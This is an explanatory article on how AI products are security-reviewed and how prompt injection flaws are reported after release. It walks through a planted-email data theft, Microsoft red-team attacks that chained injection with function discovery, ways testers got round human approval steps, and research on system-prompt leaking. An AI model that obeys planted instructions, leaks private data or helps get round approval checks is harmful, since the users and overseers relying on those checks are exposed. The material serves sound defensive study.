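# Security reviews of AI products and the injection flaws found after release

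## What an injection flaw is and what a security review looks for

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. It threatens products built on such models, such as chat assistants, browsers with a built-in assistant, coding tools and email managers. In a security review, people systematically examine a product for ways to misuse it, and someone must then fix or accept each finding. Reviews before release have not kept injection flaws out of products on the market. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), lists seventeen cases between April 2023 and June 2025 in which researchers showed that attackers could use planted text to steal data from a released product. The list includes products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Slack.

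### How text reaches the model

A language model takes in text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To make a product from a model, a developer writes a system prompt, a standing description of the job in ordinary language, which comes before all other text. The user's request comes next, and then the product's software adds material from elsewhere, such as documents or web pages. Many products are now agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them act, for example by reading mail, browsing or running commands. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an agent as a loop in which software runs the model, carries out the tool call that the model's output specifies, adds the result to the text and runs the model again.

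The example here is an invented mail assistant. Its user manages the office of a small firm and asks every morning for a summary of her inbox. In the system prompt, the developer tells the model to be brief and put urgent items first. The software fetches the unread messages and adds them to her request, and the model writes the summary. The assistant can also search older mail and send replies, because customers wanted more than summaries.

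By the time the model runs, the developer's instructions, the request, the messages and any tool results form one sequence. Developers label each stretch of text by source and train models to rank the sources, so that a model may use a tool result in its answer but should never take orders from it. Whether a model keeps to that ranking depends on its training. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well models distinguish the labelled sources. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity alone. When they applied the classifier to text whose label and style disagreed, its output matched the style. Text that sounds like a user's request registers inside the model much as a real one does, even when it is labelled as a web page. The measured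 confusion also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents send out private data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve their goal in a stated test) was 2% where confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. These experiments used models from 2025, and later ones may do better.

Even perfect labels would leave a difficulty, because the same words can be harmless or hostile. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a document with a line asking the reader to send a finished report to a certain address. That line is content to describe if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. Who wrote the text also matters, because a request for confidential figures is routine from a colleague but alarming from a stranger.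 A filter that checks only the wording therefore lacks the information it needs to tell whether the text is hostile.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older flaw in websites. SQL is a language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written site pastes a visitor's form input into a database command, so a visitor who enters fragments of SQL can make the database run them. In both kinds of injection, trusted and untrusted text end up in the same string.

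Developers can prevent the older problem, SQL injection, with parameterised queries. The developer gives the database a command with empty slots, and the visitor's text goes into the slots as values. The database engine cannot treat those values as commands, whatever they contain, so this works without anyone having to recognise an attack.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a note by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, calls the comparison dangerous because security staff with web experience tend to assume the two flaws are alike and may expect a similar repair. A language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, with no built-in separation between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to favour the system prompt, mark outside text as data, or screen it for suspicious content, but these measures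 only lower the odds of a successful attack. Researchers at UC Berkeley have come closer to parameterisation with a method that converts instructions and data into separate formats and trains a model to read them. IBM's *How to prevent prompt injection attacks* reports that this sharply reduced the success of some injections, but others still got through.

Willison and David C disagree less about the problem than their names for it suggest. Both trace it to the same mixing of text, and Willison also wrote that nobody knows a fully reliable way to prevent it. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that a less privileged party tricks into using them on its behalf. Thinking of the model this way encourages designers to limit what it may do. David C adds that a language model may be a poor fit for a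 system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

His claim that there may never be a full fix is a hedged judgement, but others have made similar claims. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved" (Fortune, 2025). Six months later, Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security project OWASP, still called it an unsolved problem of architecture (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

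### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types text meant to override the developer's instructions. A user might do this to make the mail assistant reveal its system prompt or write things its developer forbade. In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts such text in material the model reads while working, such as an email or web page. NIST points out that the user is often the person harmed by these indirect attacks.

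Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They observed that once a product retrieves outside material, data and instructions become harder to tell apart, and an attacker no longer needs access to the product. In a test with Microsoft's Bing Chat, instructions on a web page affected the model even though human visitors could not see them. They also foresaw attacks delivered by email, when assistants for mail programs had only just appeared.

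Developers sometimes confuse injection with jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model out of its restrictions, such as those on dangerous recipes. Willison thinks this confusion is harmful. A team that thinks prompt injection means a user provoking embarrassing output may decide that the company that trained the model is responsible for the problem, and never check whether a stranger's email could harm its customers.

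### Three conditions for data theft

An injected instruction cannot steal anything by itself. Willison named three conditions that together make theft possible, and called the combination the "lethal trifecta":

- The agent has access to private data.
- It takes in text that an attacker could have written.
- It has some way to send data out.

The mail assistant meets all three conditions as soon as its developer connects it to a mailbox. It reads private mail, anyone who knows the address can send it text, and it can send mail. A product that only summarised public web pages would meet the second condition and perhaps the third, but it would have no private data to steal.

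Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injection, an agent should have no more than two of the three properties within a session, and an agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as human approval. Meta widened the third property to cover any change an agent can make, so deleting a message counts even if no data leaves the system.

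Neither version guarantees safety. Fogel told his audience in June 2026 that research had already shown attacks that work with only two of the properties. This is partly because Meta designed the rule to prevent the worst outcomes. For example, an assistant that can't send anything can still give its user a false summary.

### One planted email, from arrival to leak

Suppose a stranger writes to the office manager about delivery dates. Further down, the message contains a request for the assistant to send the firm's correspondence with its bank to an outside address.

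The first chance to stop the message is when it arrives overnight. The assistant could process mail only from known senders. That would block this stranger, but it would also leave every new customer out of the summary, and it would fail if the attacker wrote from a colleague's hijacked account. A filter could instead scan incoming mail for injections. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can keep rewording a request. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reported that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible requests. A filter has little to detect in a passage that reads like ordinary office business.

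When a manager asks her email assistant for a morning summary, the software includes a stranger's message in the text it gives the model. The developer can mark the message as outside data, which makes the model less likely to follow instructions in it. Withdrawing the model's tools is a firmer measure. David C cites a rule from an exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to the level of whoever supplied the text it is processing. A stranger has no right to search the manager's archive or send mail in her name, so the assistant should have neither tool while it reads the stranger's message.

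Suppose the developer has done none of this, and the model follows the passage. It calls the search tool to find messages from the bank, although the manager's request needed only unread mail. The search would have returned nothing if the developer had limited the tool to what the task required. Instead, it returns two years of correspondence, which is added to the model's input.

The next output calls the send tool with the stranger's address and the stolen text. An allowlist, which permits only listed destinations or actions, could block the address. The software could also show the manager the recipient and the draft and wait for her approval, though Meta concedes that people confirm such warnings blindly. The model can also leak the text without sending an email. If the program that displays the summary loads images from the web, the model can include an image whose address contains the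 stolen text. Loading the image sends that text to whoever runs the server at the address. Willison lists image loading, links that a user might click and any request to an outside service as ways to leak data, and considers the possible routes almost limitless.

The manager sees a normal summary, but if the developer logs tool calls, someone may notice in the log that a request for a summary led to a search for bank correspondence. David C expects attackers to need several tries, so someone may also notice failed tool calls in the log before an attempt succeeds.

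### Flaws in the model and flaws in the software around it

That sequence contains two kinds of failure. The model followed instructions in a stranger's text, which is a flaw in its behaviour. The search tool had access to too much mail, the send tool accepted any address, and the display loaded images from anywhere. Those are flaws in the software around the model, and a programmer can find them by reading the code or the design.

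If the developer restricts the send tool to an allowlist, the tool will always refuse an address that isn't on it, whatever the model outputs. Further training may make the model follow injected instructions less often, but models do not respond identically on every run, and a new wording may succeed where the last one failed. According to Willison, vendors promptly fixed almost all the cases on his list, usually by blocking the route by which the data had left. A vendor can therefore close a report in good faith while the model remains just as easy to mislead, and another researcher can repeat the attack by finding a different route.

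Real cases usually combine the two. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) describes how an email misled the model in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and how data could leave because a link filter missed one way of writing links and an allowlist was too broad. Software controls also have limits. An allowlist of recipients offers no protection if the attacker controls a colleague's mailbox, and Fogel said that lists of approved commands had made some attacks on agents easier, because the commands the attacker needed were already on them. NIST advises that designers may assume injection will be possible wherever a model processes untrusted input, and build the rest of the system accordingly.

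### What a review writes down

Reviewers work from a threat model, a written account of what must be protected, who might attack it, and how data and commands reach it. Course slides from UT Austin reduce the task to finding pairs of an untrusted source, such as an email or web page, and a dangerous "sink", such as a network connection, through which text from that source could do harm. For the mail assistant, the first pair is any incoming message and the send tool. Other product features can add more pairs. If the assistant keeps a memory between sessions, a passage planted in an email may cause it to store a rule there, and Chang and colleagues warn that such a rule can return as trusted guidance long after the email arrived.

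A red team then tries the paths. Its members attack a system, with the owner's consent, to find weaknesses. The next section describes a review in the order a large developer carries it out.

Reviewers record each weakness as a finding, with its conditions, evidence, severity and a proposed fix. Severity depends on how much harm the weakness could do and how easily an attacker could exploit it. For the mail assistant, one finding might be that anyone who can email the user can obtain her older messages if she asks for a summary while the planted email is unread. The evidence would be a logged run on a test account. Reviewers would probably grade the severity as high, since the attacker needs no password and the victim does nothing unusual. They might propose an allowlist for recipients and a block on outside images.

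If outsiders discover the same weakness after release, it may also receive a CVE, a public identifier for one known vulnerability. EchoLeak's identifier, CVE-2025-32711, covers only that flaw in Microsoft's product, and prompt injection in general has no fix that a CVE could track. After a review of the mail assistant, its developer can likewise fix the send tool and the image display, but the model may still follow instructions in a stranger's email. Someone with authority over the product has to decide whether to accept that risk.

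## How a large developer reviews AI products before release

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018 to look for ordinary security flaws and for ways to fool the machine-learning models of the time. As the company added language models to its products, the team began attacking those models too. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations the team ran between 2021 and October 2024, covering more than 100 products. Apps and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants) 15%, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. About three-quarters of the products were therefore software built around a model.

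The authors draw eight lessons from this work:

1. Find out what a system can do and where people will use it.
2. Simple attacks are often enough to break an AI system.
3. Red teaming is different from benchmarking.
4. Automation helps a team test more of the possible risks.
5. Red teaming still depends on human judgement.
6. Harmful content is widespread but hard to measure.
7. Language models make existing security risks worse and add new ones.
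8. The work of securing an AI system is never complete.

### Deciding what to test

Microsoft's red team attacks far fewer products than the company reviews. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features went through pre-release review between July 2025 and June 2026. Employees answer a few factual questions about a planned release, and an automated system uses the answers to assign requirements to that release. The product's own team assesses the risks and tests the safeguards, and reviewers check the results.

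The red team is a central group that tests the highest-risk systems before deployment, according to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* filing with the OECD. The team ran more than 100 operations in 2025. The 2,500 reviews were counted over a different twelve months, and one operation can include several products, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the red team does not test most releases.

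The team first decides which harms to look for in a product. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the possible damage and working back to the ways an attacker could cause it. For the mail assistant in the previous section, the team might start with a stranger obtaining the firm's bank correspondence. It would then work back to the send tool and the image display, then to the search tool, and finally to the incoming message. This step produces a list of harms and the paths that lead to them.

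Reviewers can shorten the list of attacks to test by considering the model's abilities. A small model may not understand encoded instructions, so testing it with encoded attacks would waste time. A larger model may understand them, and its greater skill at following instructions may also make it easier to misuse. The setting also matters, because the same model poses a much greater risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write stories.

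### The threat model

The red team describes each attack under five headings. The paper illustrates them with a product much like the mail assistant:

| Part | What the team records | Email example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | An assistant that summarises a user's email |
| Actor | The person the team imitates | A scammer |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, its methods and the steps to reproduce it | An email with a hidden instruction to show a malicious link |
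| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | The model struggles to tell instructions from data |
| Impact | The resulting harm | Stolen data or malware, depending on the link |

Where possible, the team matches its methods to entries in two public catalogues of attacks, MITRE ATT&CK for computer systems in general and MITRE ATLAS for AI. It divides impacts into security impacts, such as exfiltration (sending private data to a place the attacker can read), and safety impacts, such as generating illegal or hateful content.

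The actor doesn't have to be hostile. In one case study, the testers played users in distress to see how a chatbot would respond. The paper says harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker deliberately seeks it. The reviews therefore cover more than injection flaws, and the share of operations that looked for safety problems grew over the period.

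### Attacking by hand and by machine

The testers then choose their methods. Much academic research uses gradient-based attacks, in which the attacker calculates how changes to an input affect the model's output, then adjusts the input until the model gives the desired answer. These attacks need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most commercial products don't provide. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic methods often worked just as well. For example, one image-reading model usually refused harmful requests in text but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions on a picture.

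The testers' most effective attacks often combined several weaknesses. In one operation, they wrote prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of a product's internal functions. They then used indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection, to make the model write a script that ran those functions and sent out private user data. Someone testing only the model might have noticed the odd answers but missed that they led to a data leak.

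Testing by hand became impractical as the number of products grew, so the team built PyRIT, a free toolkit for automated attacks. It includes prompts, converters that rewrite them in other forms, attack strategies that continue over several turns, and scorers that check whether an attack worked. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the team can run an attack repeatedly to estimate how often it succeeds. People still decide which risks matter, design attacks on the whole system, and assess answers in fields such as medicine.

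PyRIT can save a lot of time, but the results depend on the scorer. In the 2024 BlueHat India talk *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications*, the team said that PyRIT had saved close to 160 hours of manual probing in one example, but that the scorer frequently broke when they tested for harmful content. Microsoft reports that its researchers have since found serious problems with the validity of common red-team metrics and of tests in which one model judges another. Data theft is easier to score than offensive content because testers can check whether the stolen text reached their address.

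Other developers can use the same methods. In November, Microsoft (2025) extended its AI Red Teaming Agent, a service based on PyRIT, to let customers test agents as well as models.

### Report, fix and retest

The red team gives its findings to the product team. Microsoft grades severity before and after release with its "bug bar", a published scale for common AI security flaws and content problems.

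The red team only identifies risks, while the product team has the staff and budget to fix them, so the people who understand an attack best aren't the ones changing the code. After the fix, someone must retest the product by repeating the attack and variants of it. For the mail assistant, testers would send the planted email again, try reworded versions, and check whether the data could leave by another route.

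Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend "break-fix cycles", in which a developer alternates between attacking a system and fixing it until it withstands a wide range of attacks. Microsoft used this method on its Phi-3 language models. Developers need to repeat the cycle partly because a fix can introduce a new risk.

Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) presents RAMPART, a newer tool that turns red-team findings and real incidents into tests that can run automatically as developers change their code. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of the red team told IT Brew that engineers could also run them before release. Microsoft has used the tool to cut a week's worth of vulnerability testing to hours, according to SC Media's *Microsoft releases new AI red teaming tools for developers*. Such tests are good at catching old flaws that return after an update, but they help less against attacks nobody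 has thought of.

This is part of the paper's claim that the work is never complete. The paper also cites theoretical research showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. Training can make that prompt harder to find but can't eliminate it. The practical aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. Regulation can help by requiring better security and punishing attackers.

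The authors expect prompt injection to follow the path of buffer overflows, an older flaw in which a program writes more data into memory than it has reserved space for. Developers never eliminated buffer overflows, but they made them much less of a problem with layers of protection and safer designs. The paper leaves open when a product team should stop testing, since it sets no number of rounds or attack success rate at which a product is ready for release.

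### An ordinary web flaw in an AI application

One of the paper's five case studies concerns an application that used generative AI to process videos. It relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video program. That version had a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets outsiders make a server send requests to addresses they choose. This is dangerous because a company's server can often reach internal machines that the public can't.

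The red team acted as a hostile user. It scanned the services behind the application, then uploaded a malicious version of a playlist file, which normally tells a video program where to find the parts of a video. It checked the service's replies for details of internal resources. An attacker could have used the flaw to reach those resources and gain higher privileges. The developers fixed the flaw by updating FFmpeg, the video-processing program, and moving it into an isolated environment without network access.

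The language model played no part in the attack, so retraining it would not have helped. A reviewer could have found the flaw by checking the version numbers of the application's components, but not by testing only the model's answers. The update removed the known flaw, and isolation limits the damage if someone finds another one in FFmpeg.

The case shows that an AI product inherits the weaknesses of all its other software, but a single case is too little to judge how common such flaws are. In its 2024 talk, the team said prompt injection got all the attention while traditional failures still had "top billing". Its examples included passwords or similar credentials left in the source code of a Copilot product. The talk's abstract gives no count of either kind of flaw, and the team's later work on agents gives injection a larger role.

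### Why red teaming is not benchmarking

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests with a scoring method. Developers run several models on the same set and compare the results, which takes much less human effort than red teaming. At Microsoft, separate teams run the safety benchmarks.

Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from benchmarking because a benchmark can only measure harms that someone has already defined, and new abilities can bring new harms. For example, a score on an existing set of prompts would have revealed little about whether a language model could automate scams. To find out, the red team got the model to accept the task, gave it information about persuasion techniques, and connected it to software that converts speech to text and back. The resulting system could hold a spoken conversation with a victim.

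The other reason is that a general benchmark doesn't include the mail assistant's particular tools or the contents of the office manager's archive. Its tests are also fixed, whereas a red team can use adaptive attacks, which it revises in response to the product's defences. If a filter catches a planted request, a tester can rewrite it as a routine note from the bank. Once the attack works, the team can add it to a benchmark.

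### New rules for agents

Microsoft's rules for secure software, the Security Development Lifecycle, predate language models. In February, Microsoft (2026) extended them to six AI topics: threat modelling, monitoring, AI memory protection, agent identities and permissions, model publishing, and shutdown mechanisms. The company acknowledged that model updates, new tools and changes in agent behaviour outpace traditional reviews and leave less time for testing. Even a sound review can therefore go out of date.

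The company also introduced threat modelling designed for agents. It covers tool misuse, gradual acquisition of permissions, interference between agents, and memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in an agent's stored memory. More than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on these methods, so product teams now do some of the work that the 2025 paper describes the red team doing.

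Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports on twelve months of attacks against deployed agents. Testers most consistently exploited human approval, the step in which an agent asks its user before acting. Some users received so many requests that they stopped reading them. In other cases, the model decided when to ask, and the testers influenced that decision. They also divided harmful actions into steps that each looked harmless. Several attacks went from an outside message to a serious result, such as stolen data, with no human involvement after the user started the agent.

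Indirect prompt injection was the most reliable method of attack, and testers often combined it with memory poisoning. Many of the most damaging attacks also relied on details of the agent's design, which the agent would often reveal when asked. Microsoft describes these frequencies only in words, such as "very high", so readers can't calculate an attack success rate. It recommends that fixed rules, rather than the model, decide when an agent must ask for approval. The software should also write the approval request from the actual tool call, because an attacker may have influenced the agent's own description.

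These findings matter for Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send email and manage calendars in Microsoft 365. Microsoft's reviewers and its red team together identified the agent's main risks, including indirect injection. The product team then ran its own tests and, according to Microsoft, found "a higher degree of resistance", but the company published no figure for this result. Cowork flags suspected injections and can access only data that its user can already access. It also asks before sending or changing anything, unless the user gave permission in the original request. Microsoft released Cowork to a limited group in March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

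The limit on data access would not protect the office manager, who already has permission to read the bank correspondence. The office manager would depend largely on the approval step, the kind of control that Microsoft's red team bypassed most consistently in other agents. Microsoft doesn't say whether the team bypassed it in Cowork.

### What Microsoft does not report

The evidence so far comes almost entirely from the company that sells the products. Bullwinkel and colleagues all work for Microsoft, and they chose which cases to publish. They don't report how many flaws they found in each product, how many were severe, what share the product teams fixed or how many delayed a release. The team did a great deal of work across eighty operations, but that count doesn't show how much safer the products became. The 2026 transparency report likewise gives the number of reviews but not the number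 of releases the reviewers stopped.

Reports from outsiders provide a partial check on these reviews. In 2025, Microsoft's security response centre opened more than 600 full cases on AI safety or security, though some turned out not to be vulnerabilities. In a 2024 talk, the review team listed Microsoft 365 Copilot among the products it had examined, and outsiders found the EchoLeak flaw in that product the following year. One missed flaw doesn't prove that the review was poor, because nobody outside the company knows how many others it caught.

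Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* states that most AI safety testing still happens inside individual organisations, but that outside expertise is often essential. Microsoft has worked with ten outside firms on general risk assessment and red teaming, and has funded 18 university laboratories. A developer can also commission an audit of a single product, as the maker of the Comet browser did before launching it.

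### How NVIDIA reviews its systems

*Practical LLM Security* (Harang, 2024) describes what security staff at the chip maker NVIDIA learned from helping to test and secure dozens of language-model systems. They first mark the trust boundaries, where data passes between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust. They then trace how data enters and leaves, and give each component only the permissions it needs. Harang's central rule is to treat a model's output as if an attacker controlled it whenever an outsider can get text into the model's input. Bullwinkel and colleagues make nearly the same assumption. NVIDIA's scope is narrower, however, since Harang leaves out ethics and fairness and doesn't normally count jailbreaking as a security issue.

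Tracing where data goes can reveal leaks that need no injection. In one of Harang's examples, an employee keeps private notes about job candidates on a laptop and asks an assistant to summarise them. The assistant sends the notes to a model in the cloud, where the service's logs keep long passages word for word. The employee gets a good summary, but anyone with access to the logs can read the notes. In another example, a filter blocks discussion of a secret project when a user types its name correctly, which confirms that the project exists.

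Harang also describes a finding serious enough to hold up a product. A data-analysis application first checked that a user's question was on topic. A model then wrote code to answer it, and the application ran the code in a restricted environment. The application returned its intermediate results as well as the final answer, and the restricted environment had a gap that let code reach the operating system. Kai Greshake, a co-author of the 2023 paper that introduced indirect injection, built a layered prompt injection that got past each stage in turn and let him run any command on the machine.

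Harang's short-term remedy was to block the release. For the longer term, he recommended running the code in a sandbox, a sealed environment that the application deletes after use. An attacker who broke in would then control a machine for about thirty seconds, with no access to outside networks.

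## How flaws found after release are reported, checked and fixed

Before release, a developer can hold a product back until a serious flaw is fixed, as Harang recommended for the data-analysis application. After release, people are already using the product while the developer checks a report, and the person who found the flaw often works elsewhere and needs somewhere to report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the public policies of 264 companies that build AI products and found that 36% gave outsiders no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, which offers outsiders payment for reports of flaws that fall within stated rules. The rest accepted reports without offering payment.

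### Five routes to the developer

Bug bounties bring in many people with different skills, and the developer pays only for results. tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026) cites 2025 figures from HackerOne, a company that hosts bounties, in which findings of prompt injection rose by 540%. The number of bounties covering AI rose by 270%, so part of the increase probably came from researchers having more products to test. Bounty rules limit what researchers can prove. OpenAI's safety bounty, for example, allows attacks only on researchers' own test accounts, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. A report can therefore show that an attacker could steal someone's mail, but not whether anyone has done so.

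Independent researchers and security firms also look for flaws uninvited. Under coordinated disclosure, they report a flaw privately to the developer and publish it after it is fixed or a deadline passes. They often try one idea on many products, which can reveal a weakness the products share. The researcher Johann Rehberger published a series of such reports in August 2025, and Willison noted in *The Summer of Johann* that every attack began with a model reading untrusted text. These researchers choose their own targets, so a little-known product may get no attention. They also depend on the developer to respond, and a later section describes a case in which the coding-tool company Cline did not.

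A company that buys an AI product can pay testers to attack its own installation. Google lets its cloud customers authorise such tests of the applications they run, but its bug bounty doesn't cover those applications. Testers working for the customer can examine details that outsiders can't see, such as which mailboxes the firm has connected to the mail assistant and whether anyone approves outgoing messages. They usually have no access to the vendor's servers or the model itself.

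The developer's monitoring covers real use, including attacks that nobody reports, and sometimes only the developer can see data theft. Radware (2026), a company that sells security products, found an attack on ChatGPT that it called ZombieAgent. It explained that the data left from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's security tools would have recorded nothing. Monitoring can still miss an attack that resembles ordinary work, so developers also need to test it. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for universal jailbreaks, which work for any request, partly to find out whether the company's monitoring detects them.

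Public incident databases collect cases after harm has occurred. Journalists, users and researchers submit cases to the AI Incident Database, and people review each one. The database's *Incident 1680*, on the attack that later hit Cline, combines five public reports, including the company's own account. Such entries can help developers learn from each other's failures, but a flaw fixed quietly before it did any harm is unlikely to appear. Piao and colleagues linked 320 incidents in the database to 47 AI vendors. Most public incidents concerned harmful or misleading content, whereas the vendors' policies dealt mainly with technical flaws.

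### One report from submission to publication

In October 2025, the researcher Aonan Guan reported a flaw in Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks proposed code changes for vulnerabilities. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes the attack. The tool ran in GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for software projects. Guan planted instructions in the title of a proposed change. The model followed them and included secret credentials in its output, which the software posted as a comment that other people could read. Guan also stole credentials through agents from Google and from GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

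A developer who receives such a report first tries to reproduce the flaw. Anthropic pays nothing for a report that lacks the detail needed to do this. It also requires a working demonstration and may reject theoretical reports from automated scanners or language models.

Staff then triage the report, deciding whether it is valid, how severe the flaw is and who must act. Anthropic asked Guan whether the attack could also steal GitHub access tokens, which let software act on a project. He confirmed that it could, and Anthropic raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10.

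Microsoft rates the severity of a prompt injection as Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data without any action by the victim, and as Important if the victim has to click something. It treats an injection that only changes the model's answer as a content issue and assesses it separately. The mail assistant's leak would probably be Critical if the display loaded the attacker's image automatically. It would be Important if the office manager had to click a link.

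In November, Anthropic paid Guan $100, a very small reward for a flaw with a score of 9.4, and updated the security advice in its documentation. Anthropic's May 2026 policy allows the same amount for a report that leads the company to describe a risk in its documentation, but The Next Web doesn't say why Guan received $100.

A warning helps users who read it, but it doesn't stop the model from following instructions in a title. If a developer changes the software instead, someone must retest it. The Next Web describes users of older versions as exposed, which implies that newer ones are safer, but it doesn't mention a specific code change or a retest.

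The last stage is publication. None of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE for the flaws Guan found. Many security teams rely on scanners that look for known CVEs, so a team with an old version of one of these tools would have received no alert. Researchers who want to warn users themselves may have to wait. Under its security bounty rules, OpenAI aims to authorise publication within 90 days of a report. Anthropic asks researchers to wait for its written confirmation, and its policy sets no deadline.

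### Recording a flaw that appears only sometimes

GitHub first dismissed Guan's report as a "known issue" that it "could not reproduce", then paid him $500 the following March. Because a model's responses vary, a few failed attempts to reproduce a flaw are weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Suppose the planted email makes the mail assistant leak data in one run out of five. An employee who tests it five times has about a one-in-three chance of seeing no leak (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). An attacker who sent the email to twenty users could expect about four leaks.

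A report on such a flaw should therefore record:

- the version of the model and the time of each test
- the settings, such as which tools were connected, which actions needed approval and how much randomness the model used
- all the surrounding text, including the user's request, the other emails and anything in the assistant's memory
- the number of successes and the total number of attempts, including the failures

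The surrounding text matters because the same planted passage may work beside two short emails and fail beside fifty long ones. Google asks for similar information, including the model and context, when users report content problems, according to Briefly's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

The version matters because a developer can change the model, system prompt or filters of an online product without telling anyone. If this happens after the researcher's test, the same email may no longer work. The developer may have blocked the route by which data left, or the new model may ignore that particular wording while the send tool still accepts any address. In the second case, staff who don't know about the update may close the report even though a reworded email would succeed. With the version and time of the test, they can find the original run in their logs or repeat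 it on the old model if they have kept it, neither of which the researcher can usually do.

Bounty rules can make this problem worse. In December 2024, Microsoft's Copilot bounty rules required flaws to be reproducible on the latest version of the product, so an update could make a report ineligible for payment even if nobody had fixed the underlying weakness.

### What the bounty rules cover

When OpenAI launched its security bounty in April 2023, it excluded model safety issues because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. The November 2025 rules contained the same sentence but made an exception for model behaviour with a further, verifiable effect on the security of an OpenAI service.

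In March 2026, OpenAI opened a second bounty program, for safety and abuse problems (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts reports of third-party injections that hijack a victim's agent and cause a harmful action or a data leak at least 50% of the time. OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for severe flaws if the report recommends clear steps to reduce the risk, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The 50% threshold saves staff from investigating attacks that rarely work, but it would exclude a malicious email that succeeds one time in five.

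Google started a separate AI bounty in October 2025. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two examples of attacks that qualify, one that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that sends a summary of the victim's email to the attacker. According to SecurityWeek, base rewards go up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product and $15,000 for attacks that steal sensitive data.

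| Company and date of rules | Reports it accepts | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety bounty, March 2026 | Third-party injections that cause harm in at least half of attempts | Jailbreaks and content problems without demonstrable harm |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements by the model) |
| Google, October 2025 | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, or leak sensitive data | Jailbreaks, and injections that affect only content |
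| Microsoft, severity scale, November 2024 | Injections that steal another user's data or misuse that user's privileges | Extraction of system prompts |

Anthropic's policy doesn't mention prompt injection by name, so a researcher has to present an injection as a flaw in the product's code, such as a missing approval step. Anthropic also treats previews and test versions as "non-core" for their first month, which presumably lowers the reward when outsiders have tested a product least. The company is working on a broader fix for bypasses of the permission prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, and warns that it will probably close new reports of such bypasses as duplicates.

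Outside the largest companies, the rules often don't mention AI flaws. Only 48 of the 264 vendors that Piao and colleagues studied mentioned them. Vendors accepted prompt injection in ten of the fourteen policy entries that covered it, compared with three of eleven for jailbreaking and one of seven for hallucination. The numbers are small, but they suggest that vendors are more willing to accept a flaw when it resembles a conventional security problem.

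### Whether a leaked prompt is a vulnerability

The companies disagree most about flaws that do no obvious harm by themselves. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether users could make applications reveal their system prompts. They tested 200 applications on each of six platforms, run by OpenAI, Quora, ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They sent each query ten times and, where possible, asked the application's developer to confirm a suspected leak. Otherwise, they counted it as a leak only if at least seven of the ten answers contained consistent text and two researchers agreed.

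By this standard, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked. About 52% of these had instructions in their prompts meant to prevent leaks. Every leaked prompt revealed how the application worked, which could help a competitor copy it. In 1.6% of cases, the prompt also contained secrets such as access keys. One popular travel planner exposed its developer's key to a mapping service, and a stranger could have used that key at the developer's expense.

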